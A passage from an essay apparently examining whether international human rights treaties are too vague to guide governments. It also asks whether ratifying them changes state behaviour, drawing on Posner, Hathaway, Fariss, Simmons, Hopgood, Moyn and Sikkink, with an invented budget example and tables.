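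Posner also says that no country, and especially no poor one, could respect all the rights in full even if it wanted to. Michael O'Flaherty answered in openDemocracy that progressive realisation adjusts a state's economic and social duties to its capacity, and that the UN committees consider national circumstances when they make recommendations. This is a good reply to the charge that the treaties demand the impossible, but it makes the charge of vagueness harder to answer, because nobody can determine a duty from the treaty text alone if it varies with each state's capacity and circumstances.

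### An invented budget

Suppose a fairly poor state has ratified the ICESCR. Primary school is free, and everybody has access to basic health care. After paying for existing services, the government has 100 million dollars left for next year. Every 10 million dollars would pay for either hospital treatment for 4,000 more patients or secondary school places for 20,000 pupils whose families cannot afford the fees.

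One minister proposes to spend 70 million on hospitals and 30 million on schools, which would help 28,000 patients and 60,000 pupils. Another wants to reverse the amounts, which would help 12,000 patients and 140,000 pupils. If the government chooses the first plan, 80,000 pupils go without school places they could have had, and if it chooses the second, 16,000 patients go without treatment.

The ICESCR permits both plans, because each spends all the available money on recognised rights, takes real steps towards fulfilling them, and treats people without discrimination. The treaty has no rule for how many school places are worth one hospital treatment. If a pupil's parents complain, the government can point to the hospitals, and if a patient's family complains, it can point to the schools. Posner worries about governments making this excuse, and in this case the excuse is valid.

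The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 3* (1990) rules out some other plans, because parts of the duty do not depend on gradual progress. A state must avoid discrimination from the start, take "deliberate, concrete and targeted" steps within a reasonably short time, and fully justify any deliberate step backwards. Every state also has a minimum core obligation to provide at least the essential level of each right. If a significant number of people lack essential food, basic health care, basic shelter or the most basic education, the committee presumes that the state is in breach. The state can rebut this by showing that it made every effort to use all its resources to meet those needs first.

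| Plan for the 100 million dollars | Likely position under the ICESCR |
|---|---|
| 70 million for hospitals, 30 million for schools | Permitted |
| 30 million for hospitals, 70 million for schools | Permitted |
| A new presidential palace | Breach, since the money was available for the rights |
| School places for boys only | Breach of the ban on discrimination |
| More school places, partly paid for by closing rural clinics | Breach unless the state can fully justify the closures |
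| Either of the first two plans, while one province has no basic health care | Presumed breach of the minimum core |

The minimum core partly supplies the ranking that the treaty lacks, because it puts basic needs ahead of improvements for people who already have the basics. But it also introduces new open-ended terms, such as "essential" and "significant number". Specialists have also disagreed about whether the core obligations depend on a state's resources. In 1997 experts meeting in Maastricht wrote that these obligations apply whatever resources a state has, but the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights had said that any assessment must take resource constraints into account.

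So a state that has ratified the ICESCR can excuse many, but not all, of its failures by citing another right. Simmons adds that citizens can use a treaty in arguments about national priorities, for example to demand basic health care before the government renovates the presidential mansion. The ICESCR would give them a strong argument in that case but almost none in the dispute between the two ministers, which is probably closer to most of the choices a reasonably honest government faces.

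### Clear cases

Posner exempts extreme cases such as genocide from his argument. No government can plausibly say it exterminated a minority to pay for schools, so outsiders can condemn the genocide without first studying the government's budget.

Many other provisions in the treaties are clear enough to apply, and a state that breaks them can hardly claim not to know what they mean. Articles 7 and 8 of the ICCPR ban torture and slavery without any limitation clause. The treaty also forbids states to execute people for crimes committed before the age of 18, to imprison them merely because they cannot fulfil a contract, or to try them again for an offence of which a court has finally acquitted them. A defendant who does not understand the language of the court must have a free interpreter. The ICESCR requires primary education to be compulsory and free.

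Simmons points out that Posner's two main complaints, that there are too many rights and that they are vaguely worded, are in tension. When a treaty is specific enough to avoid the charge of vagueness, its specific provisions add to his count of rights. Shortening the list would generally require broader terms. Both complaints could still be right, since a long treaty can also be vague, but reformers could not easily satisfy both.

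Article 7 also has borderline cases, because it bans "degrading" treatment as well, and people who agree about electric shocks may disagree about long periods of solitary confinement. Posner argues in openDemocracy that even the ban on torture raises a difficulty. Investigating allegations and training the police cost money, and a poor government may not be able to justify this if education, medical care or security would do more for people. This is a reasonable point about prevention, since a minister deciding how many inspectors to hire for police stations faces much the same kind of choice as the ministers with the 100 million dollars. But a minister who orders the police to torture a prisoner saves nothing that could excuse it, and the treaty clearly forbids it.

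### Why vague constitutions work

National constitutions are full of vague language too. American courts have long applied the United States Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments", which is no more precise than the ICCPR's ban on "cruel, inhuman or degrading" punishment. Simmons says that Posner never considers what he is comparing human rights treaties with.

Posner answers that international bodies lack the institutions that make vague law workable. When a national supreme court interprets a constitution, officials usually accept the decision and later courts build on it, so the text's meaning gradually becomes more definite. He argues that UN committees have no comparable authority to turn vague wording into firm obligations. According to Simmons, Posner thinks the committees' reports "overflow with sensible bromides" that are unlikely to lead to specific action.

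The text of the ICCPR partly supports him. Article 40 empowers the treaty's committee of 18 experts to issue general comments and allows states to respond with observations, but it does not oblige any state to accept the comments. The European Court of Human Rights has more power, since its judgments bind the state concerned, but it covers only one region. Simmons suspects that Posner would be horrified if the UN committees could impose their interpretations on governments, and she is probably right, since he would see that as a threat to democracy.

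If Posner's answer is correct, the wording is not the main problem, since the same words in a national constitution might guide officials well enough. His objection then depends on whether international bodies have given the treaties a more definite meaning, and whether governments have any reason to accept that meaning.

### The proportionality test

The committee that monitors the ICCPR has interpreted article 19 in most detail. It is called the Human Rights Committee, and it is separate from the Human Rights Council, where governments vote. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) sets out the conditions that a restriction on speech has to meet:

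1. A law must authorise it, in terms precise enough for people to know what they may say.
2. It must serve one of the purposes that article 19(3) lists.
3. It must be suited to achieving that purpose.
4. It must be the least intrusive of the measures that could achieve it.
5. Its cost to free expression must be proportionate to the interest it protects.

Lawyers call the last three conditions the proportionality test. The state has to show that the restriction passes. It must identify the precise threat and establish "a direct and immediate connection" between the threat and what the person said.

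The committee's decisions illustrate how this works. A ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect speakers of another, fails the fourth condition if the authorities could have protected that language without restricting expression. In a South Korean case, the committee rejected national security as a reason for restricting a statement that supported a labour dispute and a national strike. But it accepted a Canadian decision to move a teacher to a job outside the classroom after he had published material hostile to a religious community, a move meant to protect children of that faith in the school district.

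The same document contains some firm, specific rules, though governments can ignore them. The UN Human Rights Committee states that prison is never an appropriate penalty for defamation, that general systems for licensing journalists are incompatible with article 19, and that a state may never punish a publisher solely for criticising the government. It also rejects blasphemy laws, except where they prohibit the kind of incitement to hatred that article 20 of the ICCPR requires states to ban.

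Koskenniemi's objection seems right about the fifth condition, but fewer cases depend on it than his examples suggest. The first four conditions are largely questions of fact and legal drafting, and many crude abuses fail one of them. If a minister closes a newspaper without legal authority, no balancing is needed. The fourth condition does require some judgement, because a milder measure often works a little less well and someone has to decide whether it works well enough. The fifth requires comparing the value of expression with, for example, the protection of a reputation, and there is no common unit for this.

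The test also applies to some of the treaty's open-ended terms. Nugraha (2021), in *From 'Margin of Discretion' to the Principles of Universality and Non-Discrimination*, explains that the committee interprets an "arbitrary" interference with privacy as an unreasonable one, and "reasonable" as necessary in the circumstances and proportionate to the purpose. Deciding whether an interference is arbitrary therefore involves the same series of questions, which is an improvement, although the answer still depends on the facts of each case.

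### What counts as public morals

"Morals" is perhaps the vaguest purpose on the list in article 19(3), so it is a hard test of how far the committee's interpretation can reduce indeterminacy. In 1982 the committee decided a complaint about a Finnish law against publicly encouraging "indecent behaviour between persons of the same sex". Finland said the law reflected the prevailing moral views of its population. The committee accepted this and held that public morals differ widely, that no universal standard exists, and that national authorities must have "a certain margin of discretion".

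Nugraha traces how the committee abandoned this position. In 1993 it declared that a state that restricts religion to protect morals may not rely exclusively on the principles of a single tradition. The following year it considered a Tasmanian law that made homosexual acts a crime, and refused to leave moral questions entirely to the state concerned. The rest of Australia had repealed such laws, Tasmanians disagreed about theirs, and the authorities had not prosecuted anyone under it for years, so the committee concluded that the law was not necessary to protect morals. This case was about privacy, so it did not directly overturn the Finnish decision on speech. But in 2012 and 2018 the committee rejected Russia's argument that regional bans on "gay propaganda" protected morals. Those bans restricted much the same kind of expression as the Finnish law.

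The relevant words of the treaty were the same throughout. Koskenniemi could reasonably take this as evidence that they had never settled the matter. But a government that consulted the committee's decisions in 2018 would have had a much clearer idea of what the committee would accept than Finland had in 1982.

Part of the new standard is still unclear. Nugraha points out that the committee has not explained how many traditions must share a moral view before a state can rely on it, or how to count them. Islam might be one tradition, two if Sunni and Shia Islam are counted separately, or four if the Sunni schools of law are. The legal scholar Neville Cox, whom Nugraha quotes, calls the committee's statement about many traditions "a meaningless platitude". In practice the committee seems to rely more on non-discrimination and on whether the restriction is necessary, and Nugraha would prefer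 it to do so openly.

The European Court also gives content to vague terms by comparing the laws of its member states, as it often does. If most of them agree, it presumes that the majority's solution is right, though the state can still argue otherwise. If they disagree, it usually allows each state more freedom to decide, which lawyers call a wide margin of appreciation. *European Consensus between Strategy and Principle* (2021) denies that this comparison gives the court an objective benchmark, even if it looks more objective than a judge's moral opinion. The UN Human Rights Committee explicitly rejects the margin of appreciation in cases about expression. Because the two bodies use different methods, a state bound by both treaties may get different answers about similar rights.

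The treaties leave little unclear where they name a practice outright, such as slavery or the execution of children. Rights with limitation clauses are moderately vague, mostly about morals and the final weighing of interests, though the committees have ruled out many restrictions that the text alone might seem to allow. Most of the vagueness concerns how to divide limited money among economic and social rights, where the ICESCR can be used to rule out bad budgets but rarely to choose among decent ones. Posner's criticism is correct for a large part of the treaties, but he is wrong to extend it to nearly all the rest.

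But much of the clarity comes from the committees' later interpretations, which states did not ratify. Russia is a party to the ICCPR and still defended its bans by appealing to its own morals. Nugraha, who does not defend cultural relativism, thinks that under the ordinary rules for reading treaties, "public morals" means what the society in question considers right or wrong. That is closer to Russia's reading than to the committee's. That 175 states are parties to the ICCPR is evidence that they agree on its original words, but only weak evidence that they agree with the committee's interpretations when those are needed to make a right precise enough to apply.

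## Do human rights treaties change what governments do?

The number of states that have ratified a treaty is good evidence that they accept its norms only if ratifying commits them to something. If a government that tortures prisoners can join the UN Convention against Torture and carry on as before without consequences, its ratification is very little evidence of what it thinks of torture.

Governments may well carry on as before after joining a human rights treaty. A country that breaks a trade agreement can expect its partners to retaliate. But Hathaway (2002) points out in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* that a government that abuses its own citizens does not directly harm other states, so they have little incentive to punish it.

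Posner thinks the treaties have changed little. His book includes a graph of four rights, each scored from 0 to 2, in the five years before and the five years after states ratified the ICCPR. The graph cannot show what would have happened without the treaty. If the scores stay level, ratification may have done nothing, or it may have prevented a decline. If they rise, the cause may be a new constitution or the end of a civil war. States that already had the top score could not improve on it. Five years may also be too short, since Hathaway expects treaties to work slowly if they work at all.

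### Two studies that found worse records among ratifiers

A better test compares countries that have ratified a treaty with similar countries that have not. Hathaway did this for 166 countries over nearly forty years, using measures of genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. Countries that had ratified generally had better records, but rich and democratic countries tend to treat people better anyway. She therefore estimated each country's expected record from its wealth, level of democracy, wars, previous year's record and some other characteristics, then checked whether countries that had ratified did better or worse than expected.

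| Hathaway's tests | Better than expected | Worse than expected | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN treaties, all countries | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Regional treaties, members of the regional body | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| UN treaties, full democracies | 3 | 2 | 3 |

A difference counts as significant here if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. If no treaty had any effect, 29 independent tests should still give one or two significant results. Hathaway got 14, so chance probably doesn't explain them all, although her tests overlap and some repeat the same comparison with different controls.

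Hathaway's individual results are fragile, however, and someone could support almost any view of the treaties by quoting a single row of them. Of the two bad results for UN treaties, the one for genocide is significant only when she includes controls for lasting differences between countries, and the one for torture only when she leaves them out. The two good results for regional treaties also depend on the choice of controls. Most of the good results for full democracies disappear when she includes countries that are somewhat less democratic.

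Hathaway explains the bad results by arguing that ratifying a treaty both binds the state and lets the government express a position to the rest of the world. Where hardly anybody checks what happens afterwards, a government can win approval for the position and use it to fend off demands for more burdensome reforms. She does not claim to have proved this. Governments with worse records may be keener to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

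Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) reached a more pessimistic result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*. They studied 153 states between 1976 and 1999 and found that states that had ratified more of six core UN treaties had worse human rights scores, even after they controlled for wealth, trade, democracy, population and the previous year's score. They scored each state every year from 1 (systematic repression) to 5 (rare repression), based mainly on the US State Department's reports about political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment.

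The estimated effect is fairly large. An otherwise average autocracy had a 28 per cent chance of scoring 3, meaning widespread repression, if it had ratified none of the six treaties, and a 42 per cent chance if it had ratified them all. For an average democracy, the figures were 18 and 30 per cent. Guatemala, one of the paper's examples, ratified its first treaty in 1982 and had ratified all six by 1992, but the violence there became extreme in 1994 and 1995.

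Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that states had better human rights records when their citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. They describe a "paradox of empty promises", in which governments ratify treaties for show and activists then use the promises against them. This effect of activism is plausible, but a government that is becoming less repressive probably also lets its citizens join more organisations, so the membership figures may partly reflect an improvement that was already under way.

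The evidence that treaties do harm is weaker than it looks. In one version of their analysis, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui controlled for worldwide changes from year to year, and the estimated harm fell by half and was no longer statistically significant.

### Who ratifies, and what to compare them with

Comparisons between states that ratify and those that don't are hard to interpret because governments choose whether to ratify. A government that already treats prisoners well can join the torture convention without changing much, which would make the treaty look effective. The treaty would look harmful if governments criticised for torture joined to quieten their critics, as some may. Controlling for wealth and democracy removes some of this distortion but cannot account for a government's private plans. Hathaway knew of a statistical remedy but could not find the factor it requires, which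 must affect whether a state ratifies but not how it treats people.

Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, argue that researchers should study a government's decision to join a human rights treaty together with its decision to comply, rather than studying compliance alone. In their view, a government considering whether to join the torture convention may already be deciding whether to keep torturing, and the effectiveness of its courts affects both decisions.

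States that stay outside a treaty are also an imperfect comparison group. Campaigners and foreign governments criticise them too, and some UN bodies can act against any member state, whatever it has ratified. If the torture convention helped make torture disreputable everywhere, ratifiers and non-ratifiers would both have improved, and comparing them would miss the effect. Hathaway acknowledges this possibility. The problem has grown since she wrote, because few states now remain outside the main treaties.

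A lottery would solve the selection problem. The UN has not held one for treaties, but it did draw lots to schedule the Universal Periodic Review, in which the Human Rights Council examines the record of every member state. States reviewed early should therefore not have differed systematically from those reviewed later. The reviews seem to have made governments more likely to release political prisoners and to prosecute officials for past abuses, but less likely to set up truth commissions, which might uncover more abuses. This is unusually good evidence that outside scrutiny changes what governments do and that they try to limit what it can reveal. It is only indirect evidence about ratification, although ratifying a treaty also exposes a state to scrutiny, by a committee.

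### Where treaties seem to help

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons combined statistical tests with case studies and concluded that ratifying human rights treaties improves governments' practices on average. The improvements included civil and political rights, women's rights and freedom from torture in detention. She found these effects mainly in countries that were moving towards democracy.

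In her explanation, treaties work mainly by helping citizens press their own governments, and the UN and foreign pressure matter little. People in a settled democracy can usually get what they want from the government without quoting a treaty. In a secure dictatorship, quoting one achieves nothing and may be dangerous. A treaty can help in countries between these two, where the government will give way if enough of its own citizens push. In her reply to Posner, *Twilight or dark glasses?* (OpenGlobalRights), she mentions opponents of the Pinochet regime in Chile, who rallied around the ICCPR, and women's groups in Colombia, who used the convention on discrimination against women to win more attention for reproductive health care.

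In openDemocracy, Michael O'Flaherty recalls scores of cases from his time on the UN Human Rights Committee, in every region, in which a state responded to the committee's concerns and strengthened its protections. These cases show that the process can work, but not how often it does, because he gives no figure for the recommendations that states ignored, which he admits were many.

Simmons's account would explain why an average over all countries might be close to zero. But researchers disagree about which countries benefit. Hathaway found her most encouraging results among full democracies. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that having more treaties was associated with more repression in both democracies and autocracies. Others have found that the torture convention helps only where leaders are secure in office, because such leaders have less to fear from protest and more to lose from a court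 case. If researchers divide up the countries in enough ways, they will find a group in which treaties appear to work. Simmons's finding is more convincing than most because she has a reason to expect an effect in her group and case studies of how it came about.

### Have the monitors become stricter?

Hathaway's torture scores and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's repression scores both come largely from annual human rights reports. Fariss (2014) argues in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that the organisations that write these reports have raised their standards. They now search more thoroughly, have more local groups to help them, and treat more kinds of conduct as abuse. State agents in Guatemala were making opponents disappear in the 1960s, but Amnesty International did not document the practice until 1976. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that it might in future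 classify as torture some acts it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment. If monitors become stricter at about the same rate as governments improve, the scores will stay flat.

To estimate how much the standards had changed, Fariss needed records that the change had not affected. He used lists of genocides, mass killings and political executions. Researchers revise these lists when they learn more about an event, but the annual reports are not revised.

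Fariss's model assumes that each country has a true level of respect for people's physical safety in each year, which nobody can observe directly. A source that scores torture from 0 to 2 has two thresholds, and the score depends, with some random error, on how many of them the true level exceeds. Earlier models kept the thresholds the same for every year. Fariss let the thresholds for scores based on annual reports change from year to year, but kept those for records of killings fixed. If the reports on a country get worse while its record on killing does not, the model can attribute the difference to stricter monitors.

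Fariss ran both versions on data from 1949 to 2010. The version with fixed thresholds shows almost no change in average respect for physical safety in recent decades, while the version with thresholds that can move shows improvement since a low point in the 1970s.

The estimate for the torture convention also changed. With the old scores, countries that had ratified it did worse than expected, as in the earlier studies, but with the new scores they did slightly better than expected. The positive result is weak on its own (its *p*-value is just under 0.098, above the usual cut-off of 0.05), but the difference between the two estimates is clearly significant. Fariss warns that his regressions are not designed to identify causes. The treaty may have improved behaviour, or governments that behave better may have been more likely to ratify it. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the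 Positive Relationship between Human Rights*, Fariss (2017) reported the same positive association for UN human rights treaties more broadly, and it held under several measures of abuse.

Stricter monitoring would also help to explain why Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's result shrank when they controlled for the year. States ratified more treaties over the same decades in which monitors raised their standards, so every observation of a state that had ratified all six treaties dates from the 1990s, when the standards were stricter. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had looked for a reporting effect by comparing what the State Department wrote about torture in 15 countries three years before ratification, in the year of ratification and three years afterwards. They found no systematic increase in length or detail. That is a sensible check for a sudden change when a state ratifies, but it would probably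 miss a slow change over twenty years.

Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) argue in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* that Fariss's upward trend comes mostly from the records of mass killing, because his model gives great weight to rare events such as genocide and discounts more common abuses such as torture. Cingranelli helped to create one of the sets of scores that Fariss adjusts. In their *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, they replaced the real scores for the lesser abuses with random numbers and still got a similar improvement. If random numbers produce a similar trend to the actual reports on torture, the trend cannot contain much information about torture.

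A government might stop massacring villagers but go on beating suspects in police stations, so that its record on killing improves while reports of torture stay as bad as before. Fariss's model treats killing and torture as signs of the same underlying level of repression, so its estimates will tend to imply that torture has declined too and that monitors have become stricter. Cingranelli and Filippov would conclude that the police are still beating people. The scores alone are not enough to determine who is right about a particular country. Fariss defended his position in a reply, *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019).

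Later work supports Fariss's claim that the annual human rights reports have become stricter. The academics who turn these reports into scores for the Political Terror Scale, a widely used index, have followed the same rules since the early 1980s. In an experiment with these coders, researchers found a bias in the scores but no sign that the coders had introduced it, so the most likely source is a change in the reports. But stricter reports do not show that torture has fallen as much as mass killing has, which is also disputed, and Fariss's result for the torture convention depends on this more than his general trend does.

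In 2019 Hafner-Burton reviewed the state of the research in *A Discussion of Kathryn Sikkink's Evidence for Hope*, a symposium on a book that makes a broader case for optimism about human rights. She had earlier presented the evidence as mainly discouraging, but she now considered it mixed, with some support for every side, and thought researchers were far from agreeing on what caused the changes they observe. She also doubted that the data err in only one direction, since monitors neglect some countries and some kinds of abuse.

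The claim that ratification makes governments more repressive has lost much of its support, because it rested on scores that probably became harsher over time. But nobody has shown that ratification reliably makes governments behave better, either. It probably has a small effect on average, and a larger one in countries where people can organise and the government has some reason to listen.

### Ratification as evidence of assent

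If a government's human rights record does not improve after it ratifies a treaty, that is only weak evidence that the government was lying. A government that already treats its prisoners decently has nothing to change when it ratifies the torture convention, so it may be sincere and still show no effect in the statistics. Another government may be sincere but unable to control its police. Hathaway stresses that officials get used to repressive methods and often keep their jobs when the leadership changes.

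The more serious difficulty is that insincere governments ratify too. In a *Wilson Quarterly* article for general readers, Hathaway listed Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the parties to the torture convention with well-documented records of horrific abuse. Ratification is evidence of a government's sincerity only to the extent that sincere governments ratify more often than insincere ones.

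Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 governments that sincerely reject torture ratify the convention, and so do 85 of every 100 that do not. Someone who gives a particular government a 50 per cent chance of being sincere should raise that to only about 53 per cent on learning that it has ratified. If just 20 of every 100 insincere governments ratified, the figure would rise to about 83 per cent. Near-universal ratification is therefore a poor guide to what any single government believes, and ratification becomes weaker evidence as more governments that ignore the treaty ratify it.

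The ratifications are also not independent of each other. Simmons studied why governments commit themselves to the ICCPR and found that the strongest influence was external socialisation, which roughly means that governments adopt the norms of those they associate with internationally. They may still hold these norms sincerely, since people also acquire many of their real convictions from those around them. But the fact that the ICCPR has 175 parties doesn't show that 175 governments separately judged its norms to be right.

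Even a cynical ratification is evidence that a government expects some audience to care, because it would not otherwise bother to condemn torture in public. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons points out that a government that has voluntarily joined a treaty can less plausibly argue that people have no right to demand freedom from torture. The large number of parties is therefore fairly good evidence that governments agree on what they can openly defend, though not necessarily on what is right. This evidence is strongest for clear prohibitions such as the one on torture, because a government with plenty of room to interpret its duties can ratify a treaty without giving up any position it wants to defend.

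Better evidence of moral assent may come from people who had no part in ratification. Simmons mentions women in Japan who used the convention on discrimination to improve their employment rights, and campaigners in Ghana who cited the convention on the rights of the child when asking their government to give children's basic health care a higher priority. They presumably chose these treaties because they agreed with them, or at least expected other people in their country to. But campaigners are not a random sample of the population, and Simmons acknowledges that their claims can provoke conservative opposition.

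## Is the human rights movement in decline?

Campaigners can use a treaty against their government only while enough people take the treaty seriously. In 2013 Stephen Hopgood predicted that human rights would soon lose their force as global norms. The events of 2025 and 2026 make it possible to check this in some detail.

People who talk about decline may mean that governments respect rights less, that the institutions have grown weaker, that powerful states have stopped supporting them, or that fewer people make their demands in the language of rights. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a government can stop paying its UN dues without treating its prisoners any worse, and another can praise human rights at the UN while filling its jails.

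| Kind of decline | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Less respect for rights | Records of killing, torture and political imprisonment over time |
| Weaker institutions | Budgets, staff, meetings held, reviews completed |
| Less support from powerful states | Dues paid, votes, attendance at reviews |
| Less use of the language | The terms in which governments and protesters justify themselves |

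Respect for rights is the hardest to measure, because researchers disagree about how far monitors have become stricter. The existing statistics are also little help in testing Hopgood's forecast, because the data behind Fariss's original estimate stop in 2010.

### Hopgood's argument from Western power

Hopgood restated the case from *The Endtimes of Human Rights* in an essay for Lettinga and van Troost's *Debating The Endtimes of Human Rights* (2014), a collection from Amnesty International's Dutch section in which nine other writers respond to him. He capitalises "Human Rights" when he means the global institution of treaties, courts, UN bodies and large campaigning organisations whose staff know how to operate in New York and Geneva. He uses lower-case "human rights" for local struggles against abuse, in which people may appeal to fairness, religious duty or national identity instead of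 rights, and some use violence. His book opens with one such struggle, the resistance in East Timor.

His argument about the capitalised institution goes roughly like this:

1. A government that respects its own citizens' rights gets nothing in return from other governments. The laws of war are different, because each side wants the other to treat its captured soldiers well.
2. Human rights norms therefore need an outsider who is strong enough to put pressure on governments, and willing to do it.
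3. Europe and later the United States filled this role. President Carter made human rights a theme of American foreign policy in the 1970s, and institutions such as the International Criminal Court date from the two decades of American dominance after the Cold War.
4. American power is now shrinking relative to that of other countries, and European power is shrinking in absolute terms.
5. Rising powers such as China and India want a stable order for trade and security, but they do not want to sustain rules that rank above their own sovereignty.
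6. The global institution will therefore lose its effect, although its staff will go on reporting abuses and the language of human rights will remain as visible as before.

The local struggles should survive, because they never depended on Western power in the first place.

Hopgood's evidence for Western decline was partly military. Between 1989 and 2008, Britain halved the share of national income it spent on defence and Germany cut its share by more than half, although the United States still spent about four times as much on defence as China in 2012. These figures are only loosely related to human rights, because most outside pressure on governments takes the form of money, votes and public criticism. His example of Syria is more relevant. The British parliament voted against military action there in 2013, and the United States, already reluctant, did not attack the Syrian government that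 year.

Hopgood's other reason for expecting decline was disagreement about values, which would apply even if Western power held up. Human rights norms became politically important in a Europe that was turning secular, but religion is central to public life in many of the countries that are gaining influence. Many people find it natural that a murderer should forfeit his rights. Hopgood also expected the movement to divide as it became more diverse. He asks whether a woman who considers herself a human rights advocate and believes that an unborn child has rights belongs to the same movement as people who regard abortion as a woman's right. In the same collection, Monica Duffy Toft objects that religious groups have often helped to bring about democracy. Her correction is fair, but religious groups that oppose a dictator can also oppose abortion.

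The third step needs qualifying. Logos' *Are We Witnessing the Death of Human Rights?* points out that the United States has never ratified the conventions on children, on discrimination against women or on disability. Nearly every other state has joined them anyway, so governments evidently did not need an American example. Hopgood's argument is more convincing about what happens after a state joins, when somebody has to pay for monitoring and protest against violations.

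### Whether local campaigners need the global institutions

Michael Barnett, who calls Hopgood's book "guerrilla theatre at its very best", thinks it makes the global institution look too much like a parasite on local activists. Prisoners in a North Korean labour camp cannot organise a movement, but a UN report on the camps, published in early 2014, might at least have led China to put pressure on its ally. Barnett admits that his view that the institutions do more good than harm rests on hope rather than evidence. César Rodríguez-Garavito, who helped found a Colombian human rights organisation, complains that Hopgood says little about local struggles and misses the many ways in which local and global groups work together.

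In The Ideas Letter's *Is it all about power?*, LuHan Gabel gives an example from China, which joined the disability convention in 2008. Disabled activists were afraid to go to Geneva for the treaty reviews because the government might have seen this as open opposition. Instead, they interpreted the text in light of their own lives and taught it to parents, lawyers, teachers and officials. Over the next decade or so, parts of it entered local law and policy on schooling, jobs and health.

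This case fits neither half of Hopgood's distinction very well. The activists needed a text that diplomats and international campaigners had negotiated at the UN, but they managed without the review process and, as far as Gabel's account goes, without American pressure. It is only one case, and disability is a safer subject in China than free elections. But it is close to what Simmons found about how treaties work, and it suggests that a treaty can remain useful after the bodies that monitor it have weakened.

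### Moyn's charge that the movement aimed too low

Samuel Moyn's criticism in *Not Enough* (2018) would apply even if the human rights movement were thriving. In the history he tells, as Posner (2018) summarizes it in *Neoliberalism and Human Rights*, arguments for economic equality flourished in the first half of the twentieth century and lost ground in the 1970s and 1980s. Market-oriented economic policy took their place, along with a human rights movement that sometimes wavered in its commitment even to meeting basic needs.

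Moyn distinguishes sufficiency, where everybody has enough, from equality, which also limits how far apart people may be. Suppose a decent life costs 10,000 dollars a year, the poorest households have 12,000 and the richest have 120,000. If the richest households' income rises to 1.2 million and nobody else's changes, everybody still has enough, but the richest now have a hundred times as much as the poorest instead of ten. The ICESCR's right to an adequate standard of living sets a minimum, but the treaty sets no maximum. Moyn thinks such a gap would be wrong even if everyone's needs and liberties were secure. The legal scholar Gráinne de Burca recounts in *Shaming Human Rights* that he illustrates this at the end of his book with a tale about Croesus, a king famous for his wealth.

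Reviewers disagree about how much blame Moyn assigns. Katharine Young, in Inference's *Inequality and Human Rights*, reads him as saying that the language of human rights may not have caused inequality but did little to prevent it. Micheline Ishay, in *Human Rights Under Attack* (2018), attributes to him the stronger view that the movement ended up abetting the market policies. Hopgood goes further than either, calling human rights "the ideological form of protest to which neoliberalism naturally gives rise" in a passage that de Burca quotes. Human rights and inequality grew in the same decades, but this is weak evidence for any of the causal claims because so much else changed too.

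Ishay replies that Moyn cavalierly dismisses what activists achieved in many countries, often at the risk of their lives, and that he offers no strategy for reducing inequality. Both complaints may be fair, but neither answers Moyn's charge, because freeing political prisoners does not narrow the gap between rich and poor. Tasioulas gives a better answer, that human rights are only one part of morality. Alston's complaint about sweeping judgements is also relevant, since Moyn's criticism fits the best-known Western organisations of the 1970s and 1980s better than it fits advocates of economic and social rights such as Alston.

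UN bodies have started to take up inequality, but states have been reluctant to pay for the work. According to ISHR's *UN financial crisis*, a running list of cuts, the UN's human rights office asked for four new posts to carry out a resolution on economic and social rights and inequality, but the 2026 budget left out three. The office has also had to abolish four of its five posts for regional economists. Hopgood asked in 2014 whether the movement's funders would support campaigns for redistribution at their own expense, and so far governments, at least, seem unwilling to.

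### Sikkink's comparison with the past

Kathryn Sikkink, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote *Evidence for Hope* (2017) in reply to Hopgood, Moyn and Posner. She argues that people believe human rights are getting worse mainly because they measure them badly. In Hillebrecht's summary, critics compare the record with an ideal, pay more attention to bad news than to good, and mistake better reporting for worse conduct.

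Better reporting can make abuses seem to rise while they are falling. Suppose a government held 1,000 political prisoners thirty years ago, and monitors documented 100 of them. Today it holds 200, and monitors document 150. Documented cases have risen by half, while the number of prisoners has fallen by four-fifths. Someone who compares today's 200 prisoners with an ideal of none will also see failure, despite that fall. Fariss's model applies the same idea about reporting statistically, and Sikkink's case shares some of the model's difficulties.

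A review in Lawfare splits Sikkink's argument into two claims: that human rights law and activism have worked in the past, and that we have no good reason to doubt they will go on working. The evidence for the first claim supports the second only if the conditions that made human rights effective still hold, and Hopgood denies that they do. A comparison with the past also depends on the starting date. If a country's index of abuse stood at 80 in 1975, 30 in 2011 and 40 today, abuse has halved since 1975 but risen by a third since 2011, so Sikkink and Hopgood could both be right about that country.

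Hopgood answered Sikkink in the same symposium as Hillebrecht. He mainly objects that she explains progress by ideals and leaves out whose interests it served. In his view, rights work where they suit the people whose money, votes and influence sustain them, mostly middle-class citizens of rich democracies. He thinks their support is limited because they give it on moral grounds and do not need human rights for their own political ends. He mentions the refugees who drowned in the Mediterranean without a major outcry in Europe. He places the peak of human rights between 1991 and 2011, and thinks governments no longer even have to pretend to respect them. Sikkink had accused her opponents of comparing human rights with an ideal, but Hopgood replies that she is the idealist, because she treats something that can "diminish, and even disappear entirely" as permanent.

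Hopgood's point about interests helps explain why the institutions depend on a few donors, but it explains less well why people in Chile, Colombia or Ghana used treaties for their own political purposes. One of his examples is also out of date. In 2019 he wrote that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, was about to prove that bombing hospitals works if you have powerful friends. Assad has since fallen, and Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, lists Syria in The Ideas Letter among the places where human rights may now advance. Assad's fall hardly vindicates Sikkink, though, since he was removed by armed rebels and not human rights lawyers.

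Sikkink later raised a different weakness of the movement. In an exchange published by the Great Transition Initiative, she wrote that advocates need to pay more attention to people's obligations to promote rights.

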